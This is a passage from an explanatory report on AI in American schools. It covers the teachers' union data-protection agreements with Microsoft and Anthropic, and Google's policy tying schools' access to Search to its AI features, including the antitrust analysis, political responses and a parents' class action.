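Privacy researchers raise a different concern, that de-identified data can still point to a child. In an example from Sparks, one teacher uploads a pupil's essay that describes a family fight on holiday in Maine and shows signs of dyslexia. Another asks for help writing a kind letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce when they returned from Maine. An AI system might connect the two and identify the pupil, the disability and the divorce.

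The standard treats the essays and prompts in this example as protected data and bans training on them, even in de-identified form. It is weaker on technical usage data, which Microsoft can use to improve products as long as nobody could reasonably link it to a person. Microsoft is the first to decide whether the data meets that test, and a district would find the decision hard to check.

#### Negotiating with a funder

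The academy's agreement is with Microsoft, which pays for more than half of the academy's budget. If Microsoft broke the rules, the academy would have to act against its largest funder. Microsoft has also promised to defend the academy and the AFT if a district or its users sue them over Microsoft's educational products. This protects the union but ties it even more closely to Microsoft.

A writer for NEPC, an education policy centre in Colorado, mocked the union's similar work with Anthropic. The writer pretended to be "heartened" by Weingarten's strong stand against the company, then added "Just kidding!" and quoted her on the "Gold Standard" she was developing with Anthropic.

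Weingarten replied that "no one else" had stepped up to do the work, including the federal government. She called the agreement "hard-fought" and "iron-clad", but "iron-clad" is too generous given how many products it may leave out. Still, the union published the full text, so outsiders can judge it, and a district that adds the terms can enforce them without the academy's help. Fairplay, a campaign group often critical of school technology, praised the unions for the agreement, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*.

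The conflict of interest matters most for the academy's own powers. An enforcer that takes no money from Microsoft would be more credible, so the AFT could appoint an outside body to decide whether a company has broken the rules.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic signed its own agreement with the National Academy for AI Instruction in November. AFT said this made the standards enforceable in thousands of American schools. The agreement has the same opening terms as Microsoft's. Districts can request the protections, and the company has 90 days to make them available. According to a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國教師聯盟與 Anthropic 簽約 為校園 AI 設資安與透明標準*, the terms would apply automatically to Claude for Teachers and to districts' existing contracts, but the agreement wouldn't need a request process if every contract already included them. Anthropic may have chosen to do more than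 the agreement requires, and a district should get that confirmed in writing.

In September, Weingarten told Fortune that OpenAI was also willing to make this kind of agreement, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed one by early December. Its current terms for teachers are looser on de-identified data than the AFT standard, so it would probably have to tighten them to sign.

Google doesn't appear to have signed either. It never funded the academy, so the union has weaker ties to it. Google is the leading supplier of technology to American schools, so the standard doesn't cover many pupils who have a school chatbot, whatever their districts do about Microsoft.

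## Google's decision to tie school access to Search to its AI tools

Google can set terms for schools that its rivals can't, because so many American schools already rely on its products. It began giving schools its email and document apps for free in 2006 and started selling cheap Chromebook laptops in 2011. Its "Gone Google" campaign advertised organisations, including schools, that had switched to its apps, so hesitant districts could see that others had already done so.

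Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'America's youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity'* that Chromebooks made up more than half of pupils' digital devices by 2017. Google had a 59% share of the mobile devices shipped to schools in 2025. Education accounts for about 60% of the Chromebook's worldwide market.

Google Search is outside Google's core package of school apps, and administrators can switch such services on or off, with parents' consent. Google's *Guide to AI in Education* lists Search and YouTube as tools that pupils may not be able to reach from a school account. Search has been the usual way for a class to look something up.

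### What Google announced on 3 November

In *Designing responsible AI for learning* (2026), Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, announced new controls for four products: Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four will be "entirely off" for K-12 pupils until an administrator switches them on, according to the terms quoted in WFTV's *Google tells schools that if AI is cut off, they'll lose search* (2026).

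Later that day, Google clarified on X that a district can turn on Search and leave Gemini and Gemini Notebook off. But Search will still include AI Overview, which writes a summary above the usual links, and AI Mode, which works much like a chatbot. Google offers no setting to remove them from Search, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*.

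| What the district does | Gemini and Gemini Notebook | Google Search | AI answers in Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Off | Off | Off |
| Turns on Search only | Off | On | On |
| Turns on everything | On | On | On |
| Wants Search without AI | Its own choice | Not offered | Not offered |

Phillips told reporters that a school that just wants AI turned off has "the choice to not have Search on at all". Some reports overstated the policy. Mills (2026) wrote in *Google Gemini Schools Opt-Out Now Blocks Search Access* that schools that disabled Gemini would also lose Search, which Google's clarification contradicts.

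Phillips gave no start date in his post and promised schools more details "in the coming months". LA School Report says the change will start in January 2027, and Rogelberg says early that year. Either date falls in the middle of a school year. The change will also affect districts that are happy with AI, because their pupils will lose Search too if nobody turns it on.

Pupils without access will see a message from their school saying that Search is unavailable, according to *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI* (McNeal, 2026). Many pupils and parents will therefore presumably blame the school.

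Google's policy on Gemini is a real concession to critics. In August, Google turned on the Gemini tab in Classroom by default for districts that already allowed the chatbot. Now districts have to ask for it.

Google's announcement mainly changes what districts get by default. A district that took no action used to get Search with AI, and from January it will get no Search. Districts already had no official way to get Search without AI. Before the announcement, Common Sense Media's *Google’s AI Search is failing kids* said that Google offered parents and teachers no setting to disable AI Overview or block AI Mode. The Next Web's *Common Sense Media says Google’s AI Search poses an “unacceptable risk”* said that schools could avoid the AI features only by blocking Search.

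Districts can turn off the Gemini chatbot separately, but pupils could still open Search and get much the same help from AI Mode. AI Mode runs on the same Gemini models, The Next Web reported, and it accepts follow-up questions and uploaded files.

Google's AI search features completed all 180 homework assignments that Common Sense Media gave them. They also failed in all five categories of severe harm that the group tested, including missing signs of suicide risk. In PBS News' *Google’s AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*, Google called the features "an incredibly useful way for kids and teens to learn" and said they have extra protections for young users.

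Google plans to make Guided Learning the default in Search for schools, so that pupils get step-by-step help instead of quick answers. This could improve on the results of the homework test that Common Sense Media ran before the announcement. But pupils can easily leave Guided Learning in the Gemini chatbot, and the effect of the change will depend largely on whether they can do the same in Search.

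### How Los Angeles removed the AI answers

Los Angeles has shown that a district can get Google Search without most of its AI. The district's chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee that it turned off AI Mode on pupils' devices at the beginning of the school year. In November it also disabled AI Overview, according to Associated Press' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). Teachers and other staff still have access to the AI features.

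The district reportedly blocked AI Overview with another company's app (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*). It is unclear whether the district did this before or after 3 November, so the block may have been a response to Google's announcement. The restriction on AI Mode certainly came first.

This kind of filter hides the summary without changing how Google's search engine works. It can stop working whenever Google redesigns the results page, and someone at the district then has to notice and fix it. Los Angeles has the staff to do this, but a rural district with one technician may not.

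It is also unclear whether a district can turn on Search in January and keep filtering out the AI answers. If Google allows this, the policy will change little for Los Angeles. If Google tries to prevent it, the company will find it much harder to present the policy as a technical necessity.

### Google's reasons, and what others suspect

Google said that "Search and AI are deeply integrated," a phrase TechRadar used as the headline of its article. This is true in one sense, because Google has used machine learning to rank its results for about a decade and could not simply remove it and still have a working search engine.

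School districts object to the written answers above the links and the chatbot beside them, not to how Google ranks the links. Google could hide both features. In 2024 it added a "Web" filter to Search that shows only links. Making that filter permanent for school accounts would take some engineering work, but Google already maintains separate controls for schools.

Google also said the new controls would give schools "more choice, not less". That claim is fair for Gemini, but Search lacks the option many districts want.

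An education technology critic told Rogelberg for *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (2026) that Google was trying to force people to use AI for business reasons, and asked, "But from a pure learning angle, why?" Lila Byock, who founded the parents' group Schools Beyond Screens, called the decision "bullying" and said Google was trying to keep its "stranglehold on public education".

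Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, thinks Google was responding to the moratoriums in her city and New York. She told the board's AI committee on 13 November that the timing was "not coincidental" and called the policy an effort to "hold school districts hostage".

The timing does fit, since Google made its announcement two months after the moratoriums. But a company that only wanted more pupils to use AI would hardly have turned off Gemini by default across the country. Google may have calculated that few districts would give up Search, so it could make this concession on Gemini.

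Google may also have wanted legal protection, though this is speculative. If every district has to turn on Search and its AI features explicitly, Google can answer a parent's complaint by saying that the school chose them. This would explain both parts of the policy. Google was already under pressure over the risks to children. On 28 October, six days before the announcement, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked the company to explain its research (Keith, 2026, *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*).

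### What a district can do instead

The least disruptive alternative is to keep Google's laptops and apps but use another search engine. An administrator can change the default search engine on school Chromebooks without moving pupils' documents or classes. The Associated Press reported that schools are considering other providers, and Kelanic told the Los Angeles committee, to applause, that the district isn't bound to Google's products.

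Ross (2026) points out in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, a guide for educators, that before switching search engines, a district would have to check the new one's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with the school's systems. Switching to Microsoft's Bing wouldn't avoid AI answers, because Bing shows them too. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, lets users turn its AI answers off, but a district would need to make sure that pupils couldn't turn them back on.

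Teachers would also have to change lessons that rely on Google, and some pupils would find the results worse. Still, switching would take a technology office only weeks of work, and most search engines are free for schools.

Replacing the laptops would cost far more. Suppose a district of 100,000 pupils bought each of them a new device for $300:

100,000 × $300 = $30 million

That overstates the cost if the laptops are due for replacement anyway. If the district replaces them every five years and the alternative costs $100 more than a Chromebook, the extra cost is $10 million over five years, or $20 per pupil per year. The district would also face the other costs of lock-in and have to reconnect any other software that pupils open with a Google login.

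No district needs to switch from Google to another supplier just to avoid AI in Search. Switching might make sense for a district that no longer trusts Google with its other products, but the new supplier could change its terms too.

New York has a harder decision than most districts because Search with AI Overview would presumably break its moratorium. Pupils through eighth grade would then need another search engine, unless the city filters out the AI or makes an exception. Chicago may have the same problem, since CBS News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* lists its public schools among the districts that block generative AI.

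### Whether the policy is illegal tying

Tying means supplying one product only to customers who also take another. A company that sold printers only to people who also bought its paper would be tying the paper to the printer. American antitrust law sometimes forbids this, because a company that dominates one market can use a tie to take over a second. A complainant normally has to show four things:

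1. The two products are separate, meaning that enough customers would want one without the other.
2. The seller makes customers take the second product in order to get the first.
3. The seller has market power in the first product, so customers can't easily go elsewhere.
4. The tie affects a substantial amount of business in the second product.

If a complainant proves all four, courts have traditionally treated the tie as illegal without weighing its benefits in detail. That approach is harder to apply to software. In 2001, after Microsoft had built its web browser into Windows, a federal appeals court ruled that judges should weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of combining the products. Google would surely rely on that decision and argue that AI makes Search better.

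On the first point, complainants have good evidence that many schools want Search without AI, since Los Angeles removed it. Google would reply that AI Overview is part of a modern search engine, as spelling correction is. On the second, Google has said openly that schools can't have one without the other, so complainants would have less to prove.

#### What the earlier rulings settled

Google's defeat in court would help a complainant most in proving market power. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of queries. Google appealed in January 2026. If the ruling stands, the complainant could use it to argue that Google has power over search users, although Google could reply that a school can change search engines in an afternoon.

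Mehta's case concerned Google's payments to Apple and others to make Google the default search engine on their devices and browsers. It wasn't about tying, so it doesn't resolve whether Search and AI are separate products.

In September 2025, Mehta barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. His order covered AI because chatbots had become possible rivals to search engines, and he didn't want Google to use its old methods against them. The order mostly concerns Google's agreements with device makers and browser companies, so it probably doesn't cover the settings on a school account, although the Justice Department might argue otherwise.

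In April 2025, another judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had unlawfully tied its advertising exchange to the software that websites use to sell advertising space. The ruling shows that judges will apply tying law to Google's technology, but it did not decide anything about schools.

#### The trouble with a district that wants no AI

The fourth requirement is a problem for the districts that dislike the policy most, those that want no AI at all. In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court said that a tie doesn't harm competition if it forces a buyer to take something the buyer wouldn't have bought from anyone. Forcing Google's AI on such a district may be bad for its pupils, but it doesn't take a customer from OpenAI or Microsoft, because the district wouldn't have bought ChatGPT or Copilot anyway.

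A rival would have a better case. A company that makes an AI study tool could point to lost business if it could show that districts dropped the tool because pupils were already getting AI through Search. A district that wanted to use another company's AI and keep AI out of Google Search could make a similar argument.

Google's critics may have a stronger argument if they say the company is protecting its monopoly. Chatbots threaten Search because people can ask them questions that they used to type into Google. If millions of children learn to ask Google's AI instead, fewer of them may turn to ChatGPT later. This argument applies even if schools buy nothing, but it requires evidence that the habit lasts, and there is still no good evidence on how long pupils keep using their school's chatbot.

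### The political response

Mills reported that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools into adopting AI. Her accusation carries some weight because the FTC is one of two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, but she can no longer open a case.

Senator Bernie Sanders and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, also objected. Mamdani has a practical interest too, since his city would have to find another search engine or weaken its moratorium. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts said Google was putting schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy*. This slightly overstates the problem for a district that can use a different search engine, but it is a fair description for one that has built its lessons around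 Google and has nobody to vet the alternatives.

On 1 December, Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led nearly 40 members of Congress in a letter to the Justice Department and the FTC. Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) identifies them as Democrats. They asked each agency for something different. According to Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools* (2026), they asked the Justice Department to find out whether Google is exploiting its dominance in search "to entrench its AI products" and to protect that dominance from competitors.

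They asked the FTC to examine more widely how large technology companies affect students, including through unfair or deceptive practices and possible violations of data privacy. That request doesn't depend on proving that Google tied Search to its AI tools. For example, if Google had misled schools about what its AI does with pupils' data, the FTC could act even if Search and AI were a single product.

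The three representatives also wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They asked him to let students use Search without AI, and to explain what data Google's education tools collect and how Google protects students from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and poorer results at school. Neither letter has legal force, and the agencies can decline to investigate.

In New York, City Council member Shekar Krishnan and Speaker Julie Menin also sent Google a letter and plan to hold an oversight hearing. The Council can't enforce federal antitrust law, but it can publicly question city officials about whether the schools need Google Search. Google might worry more about losing its largest school customer than about a letter from Congress.

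### The parents' lawsuit

Parents from eight states sued Google, its parent company Alphabet and its AI subsidiary DeepMind on the same day, in a federal court in Marshall, Texas. They want to bring the case as a class action on behalf of students and parents across the country. Their lawyers announced the case in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), which lists psychological, educational, economic and privacy harms.

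The parents call Google's AI tools "dangerous and defective" and say the company is damaging children's education and well-being in pursuit of market share. They also accuse it of a "gateway strategy" of introducing young people to AI at school, and say its education products give it "sweeping access" to students' personal information. According to the suit, about 80% of American classrooms use Chromebooks. That figure and Google's 59% share of devices shipped can both be true, because a classroom may have more than one kind of device.

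The parents could cite Google's internal slide about winning children's loyalty early, and the Turkish experiment in which an ordinary chatbot harmed pupils' exam results. That chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so the parents will need evidence about Google's products and American pupils. Google can answer with its favourable trial in Sierra Leone.

The parents want the court to order Google to remove Gemini's technology from its education products, Associated Press reported. Tech Justice Law describes this as a request to disable the AI features in those products. The parents aren't asking for damages.

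That would go much further than giving districts a way to turn off AI in Search. Miami-Dade, for example, would lose the chatbot it chose. A narrower order requiring Google to offer Search without AI would satisfy Los Angeles and let Miami-Dade keep its chatbot. It wouldn't satisfy parents whose district wants to keep the AI.

Google denies that its AI is unsafe or harms learning. A spokesperson told Rogelberg that the company works with medical experts to test its models and with experts in child development and education to design its school tools. Google says that the tools are meant to support learning, "not maximize screen time or engagement", and that schools can manage access and set digital curfews. It said it would review the claims in the suit. Google didn't explain in its statement why schools can't have Search without AI, the part of the policy that districts have objected to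 most.

Google hadn't changed the policy by 2 December and still planned to introduce it early in 2027. A class action can take years, so unless the parents win a temporary order first, districts will have to decide what to do about Search long before the court rules.
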